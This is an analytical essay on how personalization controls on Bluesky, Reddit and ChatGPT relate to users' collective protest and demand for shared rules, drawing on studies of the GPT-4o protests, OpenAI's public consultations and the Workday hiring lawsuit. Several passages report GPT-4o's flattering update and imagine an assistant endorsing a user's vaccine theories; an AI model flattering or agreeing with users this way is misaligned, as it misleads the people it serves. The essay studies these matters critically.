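Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, gives its users unusually extensive controls. They can block individual accounts or subscribe to a list that blocks many at once, and they can choose the algorithm that selects their posts. They can also choose moderation services called labelers, which attach short labels to posts and accounts, and decide whether to hide what those services label. Bluesky began letting outsiders run labelers in March 2024, and there were 62 labelers by May 1, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). The company's own labeler applies by default, as *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) explains, so users who never open their settings still see posts moderated by the company.

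Personal controls did not remove the demand for shared rules on Bluesky. In December 2024, many users demanded that the company ban Jesse Singal, a journalist whose writing on transgender issues has drawn wide criticism. He had joined less than two weeks earlier and was already the most blocked user on a network of 25 million, according to *Bluesky at a crossroads as users petition to ban Jesse Singal* (2024). Users reported his account en masse. The company banned it, reinstated it and then labeled it intolerant. The label left each user to decide what to do about posts that carried it, rather than applying one decision to everyone as the users had asked.

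A petition on Change.org, *Bluesky Must Enforce its Community Guidelines Equally*, asked for a permanent ban on Singal and collected 28,389 signatures. It accused him of posting private medical information without the patient's consent, a charge he disputes. Bluesky responded to the wider controversy in a public statement, saying that its moderators act mainly on what people do inside the app, and on private information only when it identifies someone. The company admitted that its guidelines were unclear and promised a more detailed version that users could comment on. It also pointed to personal controls, describing Bluesky's architecture as "designed to enable communities to control their online spaces".

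Ten months later, users were still demanding that Bluesky ban Singal. Jay Graber, the company's chief executive, shared a joke about a Bluesky user who bursts into a Waffle House and accuses people of hating pancakes. TechCrunch's *Waffles eat Bluesky* reports that when someone asked whether the company had banned Singal yet, she answered "WAFFLES!" UnHerd (2025) described what followed as "something resembling a crisis".

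None of this shows what most Bluesky users wanted. The signatures equal about 0.1% of Bluesky's accounts in December 2024, and people could sign without an account. Others opposed a ban. Smith (2024), in *Cloudy skies at Bluesky*, called Singal's views "well within the mainstream of US and UK politics". But the case does rule out the strongest version of the worry about personalization, that people who can filter something for themselves stop caring whether others have to see it.

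### What blocking could not do

Blocking people keeps their posts off your screen, but it doesn't control what they or their followers do elsewhere. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *Bluesky and The Battle of Wormtongue*, which is strongly critical of Singal, he posted a screenshot on X of a Bluesky post by a trans person who had compared him to David Duke, and his followers then harassed her on Bluesky until she closed her account. Blocking Singal would not have kept his followers away. Blocking also doesn't help someone whose private information is on the network, since everyone else can still read it.

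Singal had a similar complaint. He told the Daily Dot that Bluesky's moderation system was failing to deal with violent threats, and he posted screenshots of death threats against him that he said the company had ignored. Blocking the person responsible would only have hidden the threats from him. So people on both sides of the dispute wanted the company to enforce a rule against somebody else.

Some signers of the petition wanted something broader. Several trans users described Bluesky as one of the few places where they felt safe, and that feeling depended on who else the company allowed in. Many newcomers may also have expected the company to do the moderating. An essay on wrecka.ge argues that many people mistook Bluesky for Twitter without Elon Musk. People who wanted a better-run Twitter were probably not looking for a choice of labelers.

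AI settings may therefore reduce some complaints more than blocklists do, since a user who turns off an assistant's flattery has no followers to worry about. But someone who receives a harassing message written with an assistant's help is in much the same position as the woman who closed her account.

Bluesky's blocks are also public, unlike AI settings. Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues (2026) could map blocking across 34 million users in *Open or Blocked Skies?* because Bluesky publishes who blocks whom. The same data let anyone see that Singal was the most blocked user, so people who had blocked him knew that many others had too. Nobody outside OpenAI can see how many people have lowered ChatGPT's warmth setting.

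### Reddit without the apps

Unpaid moderators run Reddit's forums, which are called subreddits. For years, outside developers had offered their own apps for reading Reddit, with features that the official app lacked. One of these apps, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users. In April 2023, Reddit announced plans to charge for access to its data. The price it set, $0.24 per 1,000 requests, was more than their developers could afford. When the apps closed on July 1, their users had to move to Reddit's own app or website, and they often lost their bookmarks, lists and custom settings.

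Leaving Reddit was harder than changing a setting, because a subreddit's members and discussions don't move when one person leaves. Hirschman's theory predicts more voice when leaving is hard, and there was a lot of it. By the morning of June 12, moderators had closed nearly 7,200 subreddits to the public (Morris, 2023, *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*). The number reached nearly 9,000 that week, Fortune (2023) reported. The protesters wanted lower fees, access to sexually explicit content for outside apps, and better accessibility features in the official app, according to *Reddit protest blackouts crushed*.

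The protesters won few concessions. Reddit kept its prices but exempted a few apps and moderation tools, according to a moderators' statement quoted in Slashdot's *Are the Reddit Protests Over?* It also replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen them, as *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) recounts. In October 2024, Reddit began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a subreddit private. Many people saw this as an attempt to curb such protests, according to Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible*.

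Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, studied who left. They identified 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits devoted to six outside apps, and compared their activity in the four months before the protests with the four months after the shutdown:

- The number active on an average day fell by 22%, and the number of comments by 16%.
- Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45%.
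- On June 30 alone, 331 of them posted their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day.
- In the ten general subreddits that these users liked best, the total number of people active each day barely changed, from about 127,200 to 126,700.

Part of the 22% may be ordinary turnover. Six departures a day adds up to about 1,100 over six months, or 12% of the sample, and there was no comparison group of users who had never relied on an outside app. More than half of the people who threatened to leave seem to have stayed, so a company that waits out a protest can expect to keep many of the protesters.

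The outside apps also didn't show Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit would have lost no advertising income even if all their users had quit. The most dissatisfied users therefore couldn't withhold money from Reddit by leaving, just as AI subscribers don't withhold money from a company by changing a setting. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the shutdown earned Reddit $16 million to $18 million a year in advertising from people who switched to the official app.

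Waltenberger and colleagues argue that most users cared little about the fees and that moderators, who had their own reasons to object, made the dispute look bigger than it was. They measured comments rather than opinions, so this interpretation is plausible but has little direct support. Unlike ordinary users, moderators could close forums that millions of people used. AI users have no equivalent power, because they can't shut off ChatGPT for everyone else.

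Moderators' power to disrupt a platform doesn't guarantee that they get what they want. Social Media Collective (2016) reports that moderators succeeded in July 2015, when they closed 2,278 subreddits to demand better tools and coordination. In 2023, moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing AI-generated posts, and the company conceded. Reddit did not concede on fees that year, and money may be part of the reason. It went on to sell access to its data to AI companies in deals worth more than $200 million over three years, so conceding could have been expensive.

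The organizers of the Reddit protest were partly defending personal controls, since they said that the fees threatened existing ways of customizing the site. Like the voucher parents in Milwaukee, they had used an exit and spoke up to keep it. Reddit also had almost three times as many daily users as Bluesky had total accounts, and it had a network of experienced moderators. For these reasons, we can't conclude that Reddit's users protested on a larger scale than Bluesky's because they had fewer personal controls.

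### Expression without a vote

Frey and Schneider argue that such cases are part of a pattern in which online platforms make it very easy to leave a group or post a complaint, but very hard to take part in a decision. A user can mute somebody with one click but usually can't vote a moderator out. Frey and Schneider call "like" and "mute" buttons "affective pressure valves" because they change what one person sees and give that person the satisfaction of having acted, without changing the community. This claim is similar to the argument about AI personalization, but it is untested, since Frey and Schneider didn't measure whether people who mute others complain less.

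One objection is that users may not want a vote. In 2009, Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and promised to be bound by the result if 30% of them took part. That would have required about 60 million votes, but roughly 600,000 people voted, a turnout of about 0.3%. Frey and Schneider list several possible reasons, including laziness, lack of awareness, the obscurity of terms of service and dislike of both options.

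They also mention a rule in Madrid that requires the city council to consider any proposal supported by 1% of residents. A 1% threshold on Bluesky in December 2024 would have required 250,000 signatures, almost nine times as many as the petition collected. Facebook's voters would also have fallen short of 1%. A company that wanted to give its users binding power would need a much lower threshold, or a method that doesn't depend on turnout, such as a randomly selected panel.

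### Protests that never happened

Bluesky and Reddit are well documented because people protested loudly enough for journalists and researchers to notice. If personal controls had prevented a protest, there would be nothing to document. Suppose a platform has 100 disputes, of which 95 fade away because users block the people involved and five make the news. Someone who studied only those five would find angry people with excellent blocking tools and wrongly conclude that the tools make no difference.

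Bluesky also attracted people who already cared about moderation. Many trans, Black and queer users had moved there because they disliked how Twitter had changed. Without blocklists, they might have campaigned even harder, or might never have joined.

Bluesky's public data offers a partial way around this. Researchers could take accounts that many people had blocked and check how often anyone had campaigned against them, which would reveal some of the quiet disputes. They could also compare how many reports each user sent to the company before and after outside labelers arrived in March 2024. That comparison would be hard because so many people joined later that year that Bluesky said it had received more reports in two days than in all of the previous year.

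### People who can't compare notes

Some people still want a shared rule after they have personalized a service, and personalization can make it harder for them to get one. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) describe one reason in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. Advertising regulators have long relied on complaints, which often come from people other than those most at risk from the advertisement. For example, a financial adviser may report a fraudulent offer to reduce taxes, or a teacher may report a fashion advertisement that plays on teenagers' insecurities. They can do this because they see the same newspapers and posters as the people they worry about.

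But if targeted advertising shows the fraudulent offer only to people in financial difficulty, the adviser never comes across it. Milano and colleagues call this epistemic fragmentation, meaning that nobody knows what anybody else is seeing. It differs from a filter bubble, in which a person sees too narrow a range of views, because someone with a varied feed may still not know what is in their neighbor's.

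Fragmentation makes it especially hard to notice what is missing. Suppose a platform shows an advertisement for a well-paid job to 30% of men and 10% of women. A woman who doesn't see it can't tell that women are less likely to be shown it, since most men don't see it either. Even if she knew about the advertisement, asking a few friends wouldn't reveal the pattern. She would need data from roughly 60 men and 60 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

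Personal controls don't help, because people can't adjust something they don't know about, and they may even be content with it. Milano and colleagues give the example of a sexist car advertisement that reaches only people who agree with the stereotype and so are unlikely to object. An assistant that has learned to endorse its user's theories about vaccines would also be unlikely to draw objections, since the only person who sees its answers likes them.

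When an AI company changes a default for everyone at once, users can still compare their experiences, as they did over ChatGPT's flattery. Models' memory of individual users will make such comparisons harder. If two people get different answers to the same question, they may have found a fault in the model, or the model may have remembered something one of them told it, such as a recent divorce. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the idea of epistemic fragmentation to systems that make predictions about individuals in health care and insurance, where people have even less chance to compare their experiences. Both papers make arguments about how complaint works, but neither measures how many complaints personalization has prevented.

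### Complainers, one at a time

A company can also deal with the people who do complain. In *Theory of the Nudnik*, Arbel and Shapira (2020) study "nudniks" (from a Yiddish word for a nag), customers who call to complain, ask for the manager, post reviews and file lawsuits when most people wouldn't bother. They argue that nudniks can solve the collective action problem among consumers, since passive customers also benefit when a seller fears exposure.

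Sellers can now use customer data to predict who these people are, then avoid selling to them or "disarm" them, as Arbel and Shapira put it, before they draw attention to misconduct. The complainer may be satisfied with a refund and a polite phone call while everyone else keeps paying the hidden fee. A company wouldn't have to placate many people; in the earlier worked example, 31 of the 60 complainers would have been enough to protect the default.

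An AI assistant could have this effect even if no one plans to silence people. When a persistent complainer tells an assistant three times to stop praising their work, an assistant with memory may save the preference and stop. The user gets what they asked for, which is better than a refund. But someone who might have written an angry review no longer has a reason to, and the company learns nothing about its default unless it counts such requests.

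If people on low incomes and members of minorities are less likely to complain, as Teodoro and colleagues found for tap water, relying on persistent complainers also overlooks those groups' problems, even when companies respond well. Personal remedies make this worse because they help only the person who complained.

### A collective view

*The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms of Platform Personalization* (Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett, 2023) proposes giving a third party ongoing access to information that platforms already have about how the data they hold on users relates to the content they show them. This access would cover a large, representative population, so that someone outside the company could identify and measure the harms. Telling each user why they saw a particular post wouldn't achieve this, because the pattern only appears when someone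 combines many people's experiences.

Recording what platforms show people raises privacy concerns. Milano and colleagues describe the Citizen Browser Project, in which The Markup, an investigative news organization, planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds. The objection has some merit, even though companies have an interest in making it. A volunteer can agree to share her own feed, but she can't consent on behalf of the friends whose posts appear in it. Conversations with an AI assistant are even more sensitive because people discuss their health, marriages and colleagues.

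An outside body could avoid most of this by using test accounts. Britain's advertising regulator has used avatars that pose as children to find out which advertisements a child would see. For AI, a tester could create accounts with different settings and memories, ask the same questions from each and publish how the answers differ, without reading anyone's conversations. The company would only need to report how many real users had each setting, leaving out groups so small that the figures might identify someone. Invented accounts can't reproduce a year of someone's real history, so this would work better for testing the settings users choose from a menu than for testing the effects of memory.

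Detecting rare problems would also take far more data. About 60 people per group were enough for the job advertisement, but detecting a harmful answer that 2% of one group and 1% of another receive would take about 2,300 people per group. Testers would have to know what to look for as well. Milano and colleagues point out that ideas of harm change over time, and that a regulator or platform working from a fixed list could miss what ordinary people would notice. They would therefore give the public access to some of this information too.

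Milano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the fragmentation itself. Regulators could require broader targeting categories, so that some people outside the intended audience see each advertisement, or limit the share of advertisements that a platform may target. For an assistant, an equivalent would be an easy way to see the default answer next to the personalized one. Users who noticed a bad default could then object to it, even if their own version was fine.

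With a collective view, people would know what to complain about, but a company wouldn't have to respond. Reddit's managers knew exactly what the moderators wanted in June 2023. For advertising, Milano and colleagues would keep an independent regulator with the power to set rules, answer complaints and enforce its decisions.

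## What AI companies and their users have done

AI companies have asked the public how AI assistants should behave, but none has promised to follow the answers. Users have also protested, most loudly over GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts for which the best answer is a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules.

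People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates how closely the rules match people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was earlier trained on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked answers the way people would even where the *Model Spec* didn't settle the question. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a set with more questions about erotica and election campaigns would have produced a lower figure.

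OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

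The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed them against safety policy, products already in development and risks that the survey could not measure. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, describes three of the results:

- OpenAI clarified that the model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns.
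- It refused to allow more tailored political content, which many participants favored, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported and OpenAI also favored in principle, until it had done more work on safeguards.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. So the public got a clearer version of an existing rule, but not the two changes that would have let the model do something new.

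OpenAI had a decent reason for caution, because someone who prefers a tailored campaign message to a generic one has not necessarily approved of a million tailored messages. The participants judged each answer separately, and OpenAI says they did not weigh one principle against another. But the company could have explained the risk to them and asked again. It learned which answers they liked, but it did not take its final proposals back to them, so it did not find out which rules they would accept.

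The company also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up in the *Model Spec*. The public therefore had the least influence over the bounds, which users cannot change through their personal settings.

OpenAI presents public input and personalization as complements. It says it invests in personalization because no single set of behaviors will suit everyone, but also that "the defaults of a model are powerful". It raises the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting different values. That could reduce disagreement about any one of them, but much would depend on who chose each user's default. If users picked their own, the defaults would work much like today's menu of personalities. If OpenAI assigned them, for example by country, people would still need a way to object to the one they got.

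### From survey answers to rules

OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* on September 12, 2025, about two weeks after publishing the consultation. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits public input for several improvements, including clearer language in the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking. An earlier pilot with around 1,000 people had also led to some changes in the February 2025 version, OpenAI reported at the time.

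The release notes list three more updates to the *Model Spec* by late 2026, and in them OpenAI does not credit a public consultation for any of the three. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on mental health to signs of delusion and mania. It also added a rule, which users cannot override, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In December it added principles for teenagers, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false premises. Public comments may have influenced these updates, since the notes are short and could have left that out. In March 2026, OpenAI still described collective alignment as one of the ways it gathers feedback.

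The October rule on emotional reliance shows why it matters who is consulted. Some users were then campaigning to keep GPT-4o because they regarded it as a companion. Those campaigners might well have voted against the rule, yet people who have become dependent on an assistant may also be the ones the rule protects. A consultation would have needed to include both the campaigners and people with no such attachment.

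OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was still working toward a version of ChatGPT for adults. This would meet a widely shared preference for allowing erotica by giving eligible users a separate version, which is closer to personalization than to changing the default for everyone.

The consultation also produced a public dataset of participants' criteria for judging an assistant's answers, released in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. For an answer on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for example, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

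The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

Even the full version requires a decision about how much each person should count. When an answer meets a criterion, it earns

points = r × n^(1/4)

where r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average is worth 12 points. One that a single participant wrote and rated 10 is worth 10 points, nearly as much. If the researchers had simply added up everyone's ratings, the scores would have been 96 and 10. Neither method is neutral, and Hitzig and colleagues invite others to try different ones.

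They tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, by having them rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the answer with the higher score slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, correctly predicting about 75% of the comparisons.

That gap gives some support to personalization. However, all the answers in the test were versions of one popular answer, so people may have had only weak preferences among them. The criteria would probably predict individual choices better if the answers differed more.

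CoVal lets outsiders check a model against what participants asked for and see where participants disagreed. A campaigner could use it to argue that a default conflicts with public opinion. OpenAI has no obligation to act on the argument, and Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants' views and not the company's.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, an experiment they called Collective Constitutional AI. They trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, which overlapped by about half with the rules Anthropic had written itself. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

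Voting on rules comes closer to collective governance than ranking answers does, because participants can see what they are asking to impose on others. Also in 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed chatbots in small groups and answered survey questions before and after. Such discussion would have let OpenAI's participants consider the risks of tailored political messages before giving their views. In all three consultations, though, each company decided what to do with the results.

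### What protests over GPT-4o achieved

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

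Users got a better default within days, without having to wait for the personal settings OpenAI had promised. OpenAI also promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block future launches, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Nobody appears to have counted complaints before and after the change, so it isn't possible to say how fast they fell.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them objected, and some asked for a choice of models more than for a change of default. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "Please let us choose the earlier model again." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-5 remained the default, and people on free accounts could not switch back.

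Over the following months, OpenAI changed both the default and the settings. It said that feedback from paying users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more controls over warmth and enthusiasm. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems and found a backlash around GPT-5 followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. Because the default and the settings improved together, users could have been responding to either or both.

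OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It argued that the improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interpreted the decision as an attempt to replace switching between models with settings for tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

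| Event | Change to the default | Personal option | Protest afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update, April 2025 | Earlier version restored for everyone | More settings promised | No count available |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5 stayed; OpenAI later revised its successors' personality | GPT-4o returned for paying users; more style controls followed | Peaked in August, then continued with later bursts |
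| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | No return to GPT-4o | Style controls offered in its place | Reached its highest level, then declined gradually |

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked in August and fell after OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying users, but it also fell after February, when OpenAI gave the protesters nothing they had asked for. Protests tend to fade as people tire or lose hope, so a decline is weak evidence that a personal option calmed the protest. Wu reports that posting stayed high for a relatively long time after GPT-4o's retirement in February, which would fit a calming effect in August, but two episodes are too few to tell.

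The protesters wanted more than access to their old model. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o, 46% asked it to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects, and 20% asked for more control over which model to use. A post could make several demands. Like the Milwaukee parents who used vouchers, many GPT-4o users wanted to protect their own exit, but losing it also led people to question how OpenAI made decisions for everyone.

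These percentages are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to classify the posts, and has so far published checks only on how it classified users' reasons. Those checks used 200 posts and one human coder. The full set of posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, and people who had quietly switched to another model had little reason to use the hashtag.

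*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) applies Hirschman's theory to the first days of the protest. Lai argues that many users saw their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT, so they could not exit by moving to another provider and had only voice left. In 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, language about rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 15% of the others. Language about grief or friendship did not clearly differ between the two groups.

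Most of that difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also talked about rights. Posts that mentioned losing a choice in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to talk about rights. Someone already angry enough to write about rights may also be more likely to write "forced", so Lai treats the link as a correlation. Hirschman's theory would still predict such a link when a company closes an exit.

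Lai recommends that companies offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. This would spare users distress. By the same reasoning, it would probably also reduce the collective protest that Lai documents, including demands that OpenAI explain itself.

The February protest resembles the earlier worked example, in which a setting satisfied most users but worked poorly for those with the most at stake. A warmth control may be enough for someone who found GPT-5 a little curt, but it can't restore a companion that a user believes existed only in GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. The people who wrote them kept protesting, but by then too few people still used GPT-4o to change OpenAI's mind.

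In April, users protested that GPT-4o was too agreeable, and in August others protested that its replacement was too cold. No single level of warmth would have pleased both groups, which is a good argument for letting users adjust the model, at least its tone.

Users who had a setting also still depended on the company to make it work as labeled. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. In about 21% of the posts in Wu's data that contained a specific demand, users objected to interventions like this. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long its model thought when users had chosen "Extended" thinking, and didn't restore it until February 4.

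OpenAI has kept changing defaults for everyone. It made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026 and reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in March, though users could already have written an instruction against those phrases. These changes and the cut in emoji that May are reasonable evidence that personalization settings don't stop a company from fixing minor irritations. Companies have a commercial reason to fix those, since new users judge a product by its default. They may have less reason to fix a default that users enjoy but that harms them.

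### How many people change a setting

AI companies do not appear to publish how many users write custom instructions, pick a personality or make the assistant less warm. The closest figures are about choosing a model from a menu. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave figures for the use of reasoning models, which take longer to work through a problem. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day. After GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason, the shares rose to 24% and 7%. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, remarked on how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o.

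So changing the default got at least seven times as many free users to use a reasoning model as the menu had. Curiosity about a new product may explain some of the rise. Daily figures also understate how many people ever use a menu, and a custom instruction, once written, applies every day. Still, judging by these figures, most people seem to accept the default.

More people know about a choice than use it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed students and employees at a university with its own chatbot. Of the 116 who had used both that chatbot and ChatGPT, 78% knew that the university's chatbot let them switch models. This figure measures awareness rather than use, and people at a university may know more about such options than other users do.

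OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o also needs care, because it is a share of all users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had got the model back. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts that posted under #keep4o.

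If few people change their settings, settings can't have relieved most users' discontent. They could still have prevented most complaints, because few people complain. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users dislike a default, 50 of them enough to complain, and 30 users change a setting. At least 370 people remain unhappy, but if all 30 who changed the setting would otherwise have complained, complaints fall from 50 to 20. A company could test for this by checking whether people who had complained in the past were more likely to use a new setting.

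A count of changed settings would also miss people whose assistant has adapted to them through memory. This adaptation may not fix a default they dislike, since an assistant that remembers a user's job and family may still flatter the user.

### Polls and the demand for rules

Polls don't show concern about AI as a whole falling as personalization settings spread, though they might if personalization were reducing that concern. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, published a poll under the headline *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

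These polls asked different questions, so they don't form a single trend, and neither covered who should set an assistant's defaults. Someone may worry about losing a job to AI and have no opinion on how much ChatGPT should praise people. A warmth menu wouldn't ease that worry, so we can learn little about the menu from the fact that the worry hasn't declined.

Reddit posts are more relevant, but they measure sentiment, not support for rules. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while OpenAI was adding settings. For Anthropic, the share fell from 49% to 27% over the last two years of that period, which they attribute largely to the popularity of its coding tool, Claude Code. Products and expectations changed so much in those years that the totals could hide a sizable effect of settings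 in either direction.

Even a better-designed poll would not show whether a new setting raised or lowered support for public rules on AI defaults. Suppose support rises from 60% to 65% after the setting appears. If a scandal in the news would have raised support to 70% without the setting, then the setting reduced it by 5 points. If support would have stayed at 60%, the setting may have increased it. The poll also would not show whether people were doing anything to get those rules.

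The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 allows a better comparison because paying subscribers got the old model back and free users didn't. OpenAI could compare how each group's complaints changed over the next month. If complaints about GPT-5 fell by 20% among free users and by 50% among subscribers, restoring GPT-4o would be a plausible reason for the difference. Subscribers use ChatGPT more and may have cared more from the start, so the comparison would be weaker than an experiment. It would also need to separate complaints about losing GPT-4o from demands about how OpenAI makes such decisions, since a subscriber who had the old model back could stop complaining about its loss and still make those demands.

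## Where people cannot opt out of an AI system's behavior

A family that moves a child to a private school avoids the local school's lessons but still lives among the people that school educates, who will be the child's neighbors, colleagues and fellow jurors. *No Exit* (Labaree, 2000), an essay on American public schools, concludes that parents can leave schooling as a private good but not as a public good. The private good is the advantage an education gives the person who has it, which parents can seek elsewhere. The public good is the benefit of living among competent citizens and workers, which everyone gains or loses whichever school they chose. Hirschman made a similar point in 1970 about organizations that produce public goods, whose members can quit but still have to live with what the organization does.

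AI settings offer only private exit. A user can stop ChatGPT from flattering her, but she can't leave a job market in which employers screen applicants with AI.

Labaree hoped that people who realized they had no real exit would use their voice. That may be too optimistic, because people with a stake in other children's schooling can still leave the campaigning to others, which is the free-rider problem Olson described.

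Four questions help to establish whether a person can escape an AI system's behavior:

1. Is the affected person the user of the system?
2. Can that person change the behavior that causes the problem?
3. Does the change remove the harm?
4. Is there an alternative that the person could realistically use instead?

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's emoji can answer yes to all four questions. If the answer to any of the first three is no, personalization won't solve the problem. If the fourth answer is also no, the person's only remaining option is voice.

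### Applying for another job

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. The law firm Fisher Phillips summarizes his lawsuit in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Mobley was not Workday's customer and had no settings to change. He could only apply to other employers, as he did repeatedly.

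In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let other applicants aged 40 or over join Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday. At that early stage he only had to allege a "unified policy" behind the rejections, and the court accepted Workday's recommendation system as one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge has also let claims under California law go ahead.

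On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments:

- Each employer switches the disputed features on and configures them, and the employer's own recruiters decide whom to reject.
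- For the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that Workday's AI scored them at all.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't.

The last argument is serious if the facts are right, because it suggests that something other than the software explains the rejections. The other two show how hard it is for applicants to act together. They can't see whether software scored them, and the settings belong to employers, so Workday can argue that there was no common practice to challenge. If the court agrees, the 15,000 would have to sue one by one, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Many of them would probably drop their claims.

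Commercial pressure doesn't help applicants much either. Workday has a reason to please the employers who pay for its software, because they can cancel their subscriptions, but rejected applicants can't put that pressure on the company.

### When employers share an algorithm

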